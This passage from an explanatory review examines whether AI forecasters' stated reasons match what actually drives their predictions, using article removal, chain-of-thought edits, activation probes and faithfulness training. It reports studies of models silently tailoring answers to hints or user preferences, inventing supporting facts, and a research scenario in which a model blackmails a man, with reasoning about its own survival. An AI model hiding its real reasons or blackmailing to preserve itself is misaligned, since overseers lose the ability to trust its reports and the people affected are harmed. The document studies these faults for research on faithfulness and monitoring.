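| Told that inflation was 3.2% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58% |
| Inflation article removed | 41.5% | 41.5% | 58% | 58% |
| Chain of thought edited | 41.5% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The forecaster that decides while reading has an accurate premise record, even though nothing it writes affects its forecast. Testing it only by editing its reasoning would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it ignores inflation. The price copier passes when the user only asks the hypothetical question, but fails when the user removes the article.

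### When an article matters for another reason

The calculation of 41.5% assumes that once the forecaster knows whether inflation is below 3% (A), the article adds no information about the rate cut. Under this assumption, the record's 80% and 25% stay the same with or without the article.

Suppose the article also quotes the governor as saying that the bank would prefer to wait until autumn. Removing the article then takes away both good news about inflation and bad news about the timing of a cut. Without the quote, the forecaster might give a 91% chance of a cut if A holds and 41% if A fails, so its new forecast would be 0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70 × 0.41 = 0.56. The user sees a fall of 2 points and concludes that A hardly matters, even though A's swing is still 50 points.

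The test can also pass a forecaster that should fail. If the article mentions the betting market's price, the price copier loses its source. It might then make a rough guess of 42%, which is almost exactly what the record implies, and so pass.

Even an article that mentions only fuel prices can break the assumption. In the earlier example, part of the 55-point swing came from weak consumer spending, which made both low inflation and a rate cut more likely. News about fuel prices changes the chance of low inflation but not of weak spending, so only the 30-point causal effect of low inflation applies. If the news lowers the probability of low inflation by 0.30, an honest forecaster should lower its forecast by 0.30 × 30 = 9 points, to 49%. A user who applied the full 55-point swing would expect 41.5% and wrongly accuse the forecaster of exaggerating.

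The simplest check is to remove the article and ask for the two conditional forecasts again. If they are still 80% and 25%, the user can keep the original calculation. If they have changed to 91% and 41%, the user can put the new figures into the formula and compare the result with the new forecast. The price copier might report 80% and 25% throughout, so this check could miss it. Changing only one sentence of the article, such as the one giving the analysts' 2.8%, can therefore help. The user can also repeat the test with different evidence for A, such as a survey of shop prices, because the same unwanted second route is unlikely to run through every source.

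### Removing and inserting news articles

Sarfati and colleagues tested both kinds of input change on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. In the removal experiment, they deleted news articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. This gave 1,303 pairs of forecasts, each comparing the full prompt with the same prompt missing one article. They ran every prompt three times and averaged the model's stated probabilities.

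Removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 points in 460 of the pairs. In 107 of those 460, or 23%, the model's reasoning changed no more than it would between runs of the same prompt. Across all the pairs, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215, where 1 would mean that bigger changes in the forecast always came with bigger changes in the reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore often have missed an article's effect. This fits another of their findings, that a larger model in the same family usually settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

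These figures depend heavily on how Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning. They averaged two scores, one for how many words two texts share and one for how similar their sequences of characters are. The word score is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Consider these three invented sentences:

- Inflation will probably fall below 3%, so the bank will cut.
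- Inflation will probably not fall below 3%, so the bank will not cut.
- A cut is likely because price growth should slow to under 3%.

The top two sentences contradict each other but share ten of eleven words, a score of 0.91. The top and bottom sentences make the same argument but share only two of twenty words, a score of 0.10. A forecaster that openly changed its mind about inflation could therefore count as keeping the same reasoning, while one that only reworded its argument could count as changing it. Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the normal variation between runs, which allows for ordinary rewording but doesn't help detect a "not" that reverses the meaning. The true share of silent influence could be higher or lower than 23%.

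The 5-point threshold is also low for averages of three runs. If the model's probabilities had a standard deviation of six points between runs, as in the central bank example, two averages of three would differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time even with the same prompt. In the experiment, 35% of pairs crossed the threshold. If this model is about as noisy, some of the 107 silent cases could be chance movements, with no influence for the reasoning to mention. The experiment also missed some real effects, because the questions were open-ended and the probability was the model's confidence in its own answer. When asked which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, for example, a model that switched to a different court with the same confidence would have counted as unmoved.

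A premise record would make the comparison easier, because the user could ask for A's probability before and after the change instead of judging whether two pages of prose mean the same thing.

In the insertion experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in its reasoning on 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7%, and it adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% (12 questions).

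The model appears this open partly because Sarfati and colleagues counted a question as mentioning the article if any of the model's three answers did. When they counted answers individually, 46 of the 1,227 that adopted the false evidence (3.8%) didn't mention it, which is still few. However, an article that contradicts the rest is unusual enough that the model has reason to comment on it, whereas a removed article leaves nothing to comment on. The experiments also used different measures, since in this one a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the article. The low rate of silent adoption is good evidence that this forecaster reports striking new claims, but much weaker evidence that it reports the ordinary background articles that shape most forecasts.

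### Influences that models leave out

Research on whether models report what influences them began outside forecasting. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in questions and found models that followed the hints without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length and also found models that used hints without saying so.

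Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a forecaster gets most of its evidence from searches. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave information about a user's preferences to 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. For a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the information might show that the user was liberal or conservative. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

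The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the user's preference. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the information came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B.

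Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably fix this. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what the user had told them directly.

Some of the apparently silent cases may be coincidences, because an answer that ignores the user's politics can still match the user's views. Flattering a user also differs from citing a news article, which forecasters do routinely. But a forecaster that is open about an article pasted into the question may not be as open about articles it finds itself, so altering what the search tool returns is a safer test.

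A forecaster may also name a real influence on its prediction but leave out a stronger one. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni asked four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options with four attributes. For example, a model might choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni also fitted a statistical model to earlier choices to estimate each attribute's weight.

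The fitted model predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the language models were choosing fairly systematically. But they named the attribute with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. They named a different one 42% of the time when the two strongest attributes had nearly equal influence, compared with 11% when one was clearly stronger.

Freedman and Toni then removed attributes in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute that the language model had named changed its choice in 36.0% of cases, while removing the one that the fitted model identified changed it in 59.2%. The stated reasons were therefore informative, but past behaviour better predicted what would change the decision.

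The same method could measure swings to compare with the stated ones. A user could write versions of the central bank articles in which the news on each of three topics (inflation, unemployment and the governor's intentions) points either towards a rate cut or away from one. That makes eight combinations, so running each ten times would take 80 rollouts. The user could then estimate how much the news on each topic moves the forecast, even if the premise record doesn't mention that topic.

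If 80 rollouts per question are too many, the most uncertain forecasts may be the best ones to test first. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Lei measured how much each step of a model's reasoning depended on earlier text that didn't logically support it. Answers with more of this hidden dependence were consistently more uncertain but not consistently less accurate, so a good Brier score is no reason to skip the test. The study used mathematics and questions that require combining several facts, so its results may not hold for forecasting.

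### Editing the chain of thought

Editing a model's reasoning usually requires downloadable weights. In *RFEval* (2026), Han, Lee and Do explain that closed models often have safeguards against changes to their reasoning, such as signature checks. When the researchers pasted the altered reasoning into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

Han and colleagues gave 12 open models flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, placing it so that each model would continue as if it had written the reasoning itself. They used only cases where the flawed reasoning contradicted the model's original conclusion. A model passed if the insertion changed its later reasoning or its answer, and if the model explained every change of position. The models failed 49.7% of the time.

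Most failures were inconsistencies. For instance, a model might continue from the false reasoning and then give the opposite answer without explaining why. In the central bank example, the edited text would put inflation above 3%, and a few lines later the forecaster would predict a cut because inflation was low. Less often, the inserted text had no effect. Models passed 70% of the time on legal decisions, but only 28% on mathematics and 24% on programming, where an error is easier to notice and correct without saying so. Forecasting was not among the seven tasks, but it is closer to legal argument in that a model can defend several conclusions from the same evidence.

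A forecaster may give the same answer after a premise is edited because it noticed the change and corrected it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, irrelevant text and faulty steps into the reasoning of nine open models. On problems the models had originally solved, they nearly always still got the right answer. They often expressed doubt and worked their way back, and some kinds of disruption more than tripled the length of their reasoning. A user who edits the sentence on inflation and gets 58% again should therefore read the reasoning that follows the edit. If the forecaster writes that the figure looks wrong and returns to the analysts' 2.8%, inflation may matter a great deal to the forecast.

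The wording of the edit can also spoil the test. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man whose affair it has discovered. They inserted sentences into the model's chain of thought to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or suggesting alternatives. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains of thought had small and unstable effects. The effects were larger when the model generated many possible next sentences and the researchers chose one with the intended meaning. To edit premise A, a user could similarly sample the inflation forecaster's next sentence repeatedly until the forecaster writes that inflation will probably stay above 3%.

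If editing a stated premise changes the forecast, the text influences the forecast, but it may still leave out the original cause. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied each one, a sentence at a time, into a prompt with no hint. The more of the text they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The hint had biased many small steps, and the model wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Seeing a betting market's price could affect a forecaster in the same way. Its paragraphs on inflation would influence its 58% forecast, but it would have written different paragraphs without seeing the price.

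### Premises with a backup

A premise can matter even if removing it on its own doesn't change the forecast. This is easiest to spot when evidence is duplicated. If two articles report the analysts' 2.8% figure, deleting only one leaves A's probability at 0.60, so the user has to delete both to test whether the figure matters.

A model can also remember information that a test removes from its prompt. When Fezzi removed the number of patients enrolled from descriptions of cancer trials, a conventional statistical model lost most of its ability to predict which trials would finish, but the language models lost little. They could identify 43% to 69% of the trials from design details alone, so removing a number from the prompt didn't necessarily remove what they knew about the trial. Similarly, removing an article on last year's inflation may not change a forecast if the model saw the same news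 in training. Tests of this kind are therefore more reliable on questions about recent events.

When a premise is deleted from a chain of thought, the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text after a deleted sentence until its meaning no longer came back, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail took more attempts to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Deleting each sentence only once would have shown little difference between the two kinds. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, also distinguishes sentences that set the direction of the reasoning from those that carry out a necessary but predetermined step. Regenerating a predetermined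 step has little effect because the model writes much the same thing again.

A premise can also have a small swing because another premise would support the same forecast. Suppose the forecaster thinks that either low inflation or rising unemployment would be enough to raise the chance of a cut from 25% to 80%, and is 90% sure that unemployment will rise. If inflation is high, the chance of a cut is still 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.745, so A has a swing of only 5.5 points. Removing the inflation article hardly changes the forecast, but if unemployment falls, A's swing becomes 55 points. To find such cases, the user has to remove the evidence for both premises at once. Ten premises make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with premises that could each justify the forecast alone.

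Structural premises need a combined test for a related reason. The claim that the bank responds to inflation has a swing of zero in the record, so removing the evidence for it should leave the forecast unchanged. The forecast would also stay unchanged if the forecaster had never considered the claim, so the user can't tell whether the record is accurate or the forecaster ignored the claim.

The claim does affect how much the inflation news matters. Suppose that removing the minutes of the bank's past meetings halves the claim's probability, from 0.90 to 0.45. A's swing should also halve, from 55 points to 27.5. Removing the inflation article should then lower the forecast by 16.5 points when the minutes are in the prompt and by about 8 when they are not. If the forecast falls by 16.5 points both times, the forecaster relies on inflation but not on its stated reason for thinking that inflation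 matters to the bank.

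## Looking for the premise inside the model

Researchers can test a premise from outside the model by changing the articles or the chain of thought. If they have a copy of the model, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for every word fragment it reads or writes. If the inflation forecaster relies on premise A, that May inflation will be below 3%, its activations should contain some trace of A.

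### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from a model's activations. Sarfati and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They ran Eternis-Forecaster 8B once on each of about 52,000 past questions and collected its activations.
2. A language model compared each answer with the real outcome and marked it right or wrong.
3. The probe condensed the activations from one layer of the model, multiplied each resulting number by a weight, and added everything up. It converted the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a total of 0.32 gives 58%.
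4. Training adjusted the weights until right answers tended to get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. The forecaster itself stayed the same.

On new questions, the best probe's estimates differed from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the model's stated confidence. But given one right and one wrong answer, the probe and the stated confidence each assigned the higher probability to the right one about 76% of the time.

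### What the probe picked up

Sarfati and colleagues then used a similar probe in their experiments with removed and inserted articles. Across 1,792 comparisons, bigger shifts in the forecast tended to come with bigger shifts in the probe's output (rank correlation 0.565), and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the forecast and the probe's output still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

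Sarfati and colleagues overstate what the probe does when they call it a lie detector. Its output and the stated confidence both estimate the chance that the answer is right, so we would expect them to move together. If a user deletes the article on inflation, the forecast and the probe's output may both fall, but the same could happen if the user deletes an article in which the governor hints at a cut. The probe shows that something changed inside the model, which the user already knew from the forecast, but it doesn't show which premise was responsible.

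The probe also moved less in the silent cases (0.065 on average) than in cases where the forecast changed by a similar amount and the reasoning visibly changed (0.088). Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. A simpler explanation is that probes of this kind can also read activations from the reasoning text, which changes less in the silent cases.

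### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Another experiment tested how much of a forecast exists before the model writes anything. Sarfati and colleagues gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B its usual prompt, followed by an empty reasoning block and the start of an answer, which forced it to answer immediately. They compared ten forced answers per question with ten ordinary rollouts:

| Questions | Forced answer matched the usual one | Correlation between stated confidences |
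|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

Reasoning didn't systematically raise or lower the stated confidence. It improved accuracy by 1.9 points on the main test set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

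A 67% match may understate how far the model had settled on an answer, because ordinary rollouts also disagree with one another. The questions ask for short free-form answers, such as the name of a court, and the 8B model gave its most common answer in at most 66% of rollouts.

The written reasons may still name premises that shaped the forecast, because the model reads all the articles before it answers and can use a premise while reading. It could take in the analysts' 2.8% inflation forecast, conclude that a rate cut is likely, and only then write an explanation that correctly names inflation. The articles clearly matter to the 8B model, which was right 86% to 94% of the time when they contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't.

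Combining the two experiments would give a better test. A researcher could force an immediate answer with the inflation article and again without it. If the chance of a cut fell from 58% with the article to 41.5% without it, inflation must have influenced the forecast before the model wrote anything. Sarfati and colleagues ran the experiments separately, removing articles with the 8B model and forcing answers with the 32B one.

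An early answer can also determine which premises the model writes down. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models' activations just before the reasoning began. Given one question that the model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, the probes usually told them apart more than 90% of the time. On logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most, they did so 69% to 88% of the time.

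The researchers then shifted the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes invented a fact to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. If a forecaster worked this way, it would write its paragraph on inflation to fit a 58% it had already settled on. However, Cox and colleagues could rarely change a reasoning model's answers. They also kept shifting the activations while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have been directly on the answer rather than through the written reasoning.

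### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut off the reasoning at different points and tried to predict the final multiple-choice answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another language model read the text so far.

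On questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The study's main measure compares how quickly the probe and the reader improve, and zero means they improve at the same pace. On this measure, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 for recall questions and 0.012 for science questions, and GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227.

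In one recall question, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. That may be too harsh, because the reader was told to give no answer until the text indicated one. A careful student who suspects B but checks A, C and D before saying so would produce the same gap between probe and reader.

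Some of the text reflected real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. But they didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's output.

Despite the difficulty of forecasting, its forced-answer results look more like those for recall than those for the science questions, probably because thinking longer can solve a physics problem but can't supply missing news. When the 32B forecaster's immediate answer was wrong, the right answer usually wasn't among its candidates.

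These results may not hold for the leading forecasters, because the Eternis models are small and received their articles in the prompt. A forecaster that runs its own searches can't base its answer on an article before finding it. However, Boppana and colleagues found that probes could read the answers to recall questions earlier in larger models.

The two studies also share two authors, Sarfati and Boppana, and both have commercial ties. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, contributed to both, and Eternis built the forecaster. Goodfire's research agent, Silico, ran the forecasting experiments with human feedback. A replication by an unconnected group would be especially useful.

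### Changing the premise itself

A closer test would be to find the model's representation of premise A, alter it, and check whether the forecast changes as the premise record implies. That requires a probe trained on premises instead of correct answers.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models to detect whether each model represented a statement as true, false or neither. They did the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P". In principle, this approach could read both a model's probability of low inflation and its probability of a cut given low inflation. But their statements were about cities, medicines and word meanings, which researchers can label. Nobody can yet label a claim about next month's inflation, so a probe for low inflation would have to learn from past figures.

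The next step is to change what the probe has found. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They suppressed the internal patterns for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the patterns for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Texas is comparable to an event premise, and the instruction to name its capital is a little like a structural premise. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

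In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested steps that a model had written itself. Their questions required chains of lookups among invented names. For each step, they changed one fact in a second run, copied the activations for the changed step into the original run, and checked whether the final answer became the one the changed fact implied. With Qwen3-4B, it did 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activations to a random place.

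Editing the written step produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the model relies on its steps. But some of the difference may come from imperfect copying, because even copying the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that timing also matters in models that reason in activations instead of words. Swapping an intermediate result at the start gave the predicted answer in 90.1% of cases, while a late swap had almost no effect.

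Researchers can swap Texas for California, but premise A has a probability of 0.60, which they would have to raise or lower. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this. The researchers gave six open models long sequences of letters generated by a process with hidden states. To predict the next letter well, a model needs a running estimate of the current state, such as 70% for one state and 30% for another. Probes recovered these estimates from the activations. When the researchers replaced one estimate with another, the models' predictions moved towards what the new estimate implied. Inserting a random estimate instead didn't move them there.

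Balcells and colleagues also ran into two problems that could affect a test of A. When they edited early layers, later layers often restored the original information. Because an estimate of the hidden state overlaps with a prediction of the next letter, editing the estimate might also change the prediction directly. Similarly, the pattern for "inflation will be low" might partly be a pattern for "the bank will cut".

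A researcher could check for this by also asking the model whether the bank will raise its rate. An edit that makes high inflation seem more likely should lower the forecast probability of a cut and raise that of an increase. An edit that only pushes the model towards "no" would lower both.

Some edits to a model's activations have almost no effect on its behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a maze described in text. A probe could read fairly well from the activations how settled the model was on its next move. But pushing the same activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice made the model switch to it at least 90% of the time, except when it was almost certain of its first choice, where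 the rate was 62.5%.

The probe measured how settled the model's choice was, not which move it preferred, so the failed edits don't show that the model didn't use the information. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that the internal features that predict a model's behaviour differ from those researchers usually edit to change it. If an edit to A left the forecast at 58%, the forecaster might not be using inflation, or the researcher might have edited the wrong features. Kang (2026) adds that an intervention can alter the causal relations it is meant to test.

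Even after a perfect edit, the researcher has to know what forecast to expect. Suppose the edit lowers the model's internal probability of A from 0.60 to 0.30 but leaves its estimate of consumer spending unchanged. As with the news about fuel prices, only the 30-point causal effect applies, so an accurate forecaster would move to 49%, not 41.5%. A second probe, for spending, would help show which figure to expect.

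All these edits are very different from editing a forecasting premise. The capital of a state follows from a simple rule, while a rate forecast combines many uncertain claims. The model may also have no separate representation of "May inflation will be below 3%". Cox and colleagues suspect that their probes picked up general concepts such as implausibility, and a probe for A might similarly respond to any good economic news.

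Ordinary customers can't run these tests on closed models, because the providers don't give them access to activations. Lindsey and colleagues could edit Claude because they work for Anthropic, its developer. A firm that uses a closed model to decide when to refinance can still change the articles and compare the forecasts. It could also run the internal tests on an open model, but a premise that affects that model's forecast might have no effect on the forecast the firm uses.

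## Training a forecaster to state what it relies on

Removing an article or editing a chain of thought can reveal that a premise record is wrong, but it doesn't change the forecaster, so a developer who wants accurate records has to train for them. Forecasting models mostly learn from how their predictions turn out, which does little to make their stated reasons accurate.

### Learning from outcomes

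*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model saw only information published before a set date and produced four rollouts per question, each ending in a probability p that the event would happen. A rollout earned a reward of ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Training then made rollouts with above-average rewards for their question more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models.

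On 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% to every question, to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times as large, scored 0.211. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 points to 10.

OpenForecaster 8B, the model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, learned mainly from about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. Each question asks for a short answer, usually a name or a place, which is much harder to guess by luck than a yes or no. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning still leads to the right answer about half the time, so training often reinforces it.

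The reward for these questions was a version of the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but low-confidence guess received so little reward. The extra point cut this to about 4%.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening the models searched the web and forecast about 500 questions, with four rollouts per question. The next evening, a program looked up the outcomes, rewarded each rollout with its negative Brier score, and updated the models. It discarded the roughly 36% of questions that had no outcome available by then. After eight days, the models were more accurate and better calibrated.

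*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaBet, a system built on the model GLM-4.5-Air. AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates and does its own research each time. Training lowered its Brier score, summed over every possible outcome, on two forecasting benchmarks. On Forecast-Dojo the score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and on FutureX it started at 0.612 and ended at 0.528.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the same set of readers the articles found by the trained and untrained models. The trained model's articles improved the readers' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into a probability, the step a rationale is supposed to explain.

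One version of AlphaBet also keeps a notebook of its current belief, its evidence and its open questions. A small part of its reward depends on whether the notebook agrees with the forecast. This comes closer to rewarding accurate reasons than anything in the other three systems, but a notebook that matches the forecast and gives the wrong reasons could still earn the reward. The version with the notebook was also slightly less accurate than the one without it. A likely cause is that AlphaBet scores each date separately, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves later forecasts.

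### Why the reasons don't affect the score

Suppose four rollouts forecast the June rate cut, and the bank cuts. With FutureWorld's reward, the results are:

| How the rollout reached its forecast | Forecast | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reading of the wage figures | 70% | −0.0900 | +0.096 |
| Reasoning from the inflation news | 58% | −0.1764 | +0.010 |
| Betting market's price, with paragraphs on inflation added | 58% | −0.1764 | +0.010 |
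| Worry about the exchange rate | 45% | −0.3025 | −0.116 |

The two rollouts that forecast 58% get the same reward, although only one used the inflation news. In Turtel and colleagues' method, the update applies to every word of a rollout, so it would strengthen the price copier's paragraphs on inflation as much as the paragraphs that actually led to a forecast.

Outcome training favours good reasoning when the reasoning affects the forecast. If thinking about inflation improves forecasts over thousands of questions, the model will do more of it. But training also reinforces text that has no effect on the forecast whenever the forecast happens to score well, so it doesn't teach the model to describe how it reached the forecast.

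Price copying is a realistic worry because FutureWorld's models could read prediction markets during their searches, and Han and colleagues leave open how this affects what the models learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used market prices as the training target because single outcomes make a noisy reward. If a die comes up six, a forecaster that gave six a 100% chance scores better than one that correctly gave it 17%. Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on 512 Polymarket questions, and its forecasts were closer to the market's than Claude Sonnet 3.5's were. With this target, however, a forecaster that could look up the price would get the highest possible reward for copying it.

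Some training methods also separate the forecast from the evidence in another way. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Ye and colleagues prove that this can change which probability earns the most. If many rollouts cluster around an honest 58%, their Brier scores vary less when the bank cuts than when it doesn't. Dividing by the smaller number gives the cut extra weight, and the probability that training favours becomes:

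(0.58/0.42) / (0.58/0.42 + 0.42/0.58) ≈ 0.66

A model trained this way could have an accurate record that implies 58% and still publish a forecast of 66%. AlphaBet, OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label* all leave out the division.

### Calculating the forecast from its premises

A developer could make the forecast depend on the stated premises by having a program calculate the final probability from the model's estimates. Suppose the model gives premise A (May inflation below 3%) a probability of 0.60, and gives a cut a probability of 0.80 if A holds and 0.25 if it fails. The program then calculates and publishes 58%. If the model later lowers the probability of A to 0.30, the published forecast has to fall to 41.5%.

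Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, designed a similar system around arguments. People or programs propose a probability, give arguments for and against it, and suggest raising or lowering it. A formula calculates how strong each proposal is after the debate, and the system flags behaviour that seems irrational. The group forecast combines the forecasts of the rational participants. An experiment suggested that the system could make participants more accurate. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses arguments to check claims and is meant to let users challenge a verdict.

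When a formula calculates a forecast from the strengths a model assigns to arguments, the model can decide on the forecast first and then choose strengths that produce it. Suppose the formula starts at 50% and adds half the difference between the strength of the arguments for a cut and the strength of those against. A model that has already decided on 58% can choose strengths of 0.46 and 0.30, which give 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58, or 0.76 and 0.60, which have the same difference. The forecast then appears to follow from the arguments, even though the model chose their strengths to fit it.

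Separate calls make this harder. One rollout can estimate the chance of low inflation from a prompt that doesn't mention the rate cut, and another can forecast the cut for each inflation result without being given the probability of each result. Neither has enough information to aim for 58%. However, the calculation leaves out any information the model has but didn't list, such as a hint from the governor, so it may be less accurate than the model's own forecast.

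### Rewarding reasons that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps another model predict what the first model would do in a different case. The method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, the original contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and its partner is the same question without the cue. In another version, a language model writes a related question.
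2. Run the model being trained on both questions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the original question with the chain of thought and the answer. The simulator then predicts the answer to the partner question. If it is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. If none of the chains of thought is faithful, have the model rewrite one to admit the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
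5. Train the model to produce the faithful versions and avoid the unfaithful ones, then repeat the process.

One question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The user suggested that it wasn't, and gpt-oss-120b gave that answer without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It gave the same answer as before, but a reader could now tell that it would have answered differently without the suggestion.

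For questions with cues, training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it avoids a false alarm. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential cues it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well, even when the prompt described the test.

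Rewriting was also much faster than reinforcement learning alone, which can only reward faithful text that the model happens to write. The score reached 78% in two hours with rewriting and in more than ten hours with reinforcement learning. On kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%.

The gains were much smaller, about 2 points, on the related questions written by a language model. A forecaster needs something closer to the general ability these questions test, because its evidence doesn't come as one obvious cue. Skill at one task also didn't transfer to the other.

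Training mostly failed for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. This could be a serious problem for forecasting, where much of the evidence is about why something won't happen. But the failure may come from the negative wording rather than from the evidence counting against an answer. If so, a developer could rephrase "the bank won't cut" as "the bank will keep its rate at 4%".

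The tasks were two-option questions on general knowledge, logic, ethics and law, not forecasts, so the simulator was either right or wrong. For the inflation forecaster, the paired prompt would leave out the inflation article, the simulator would predict a probability from the premise record, and the developer would have to measure how far off that probability was. Rewriting would also be harder, because "the professor changed my answer" is easier to add than a correct estimate of how much the inflation article matters.

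### Penalising contradictions

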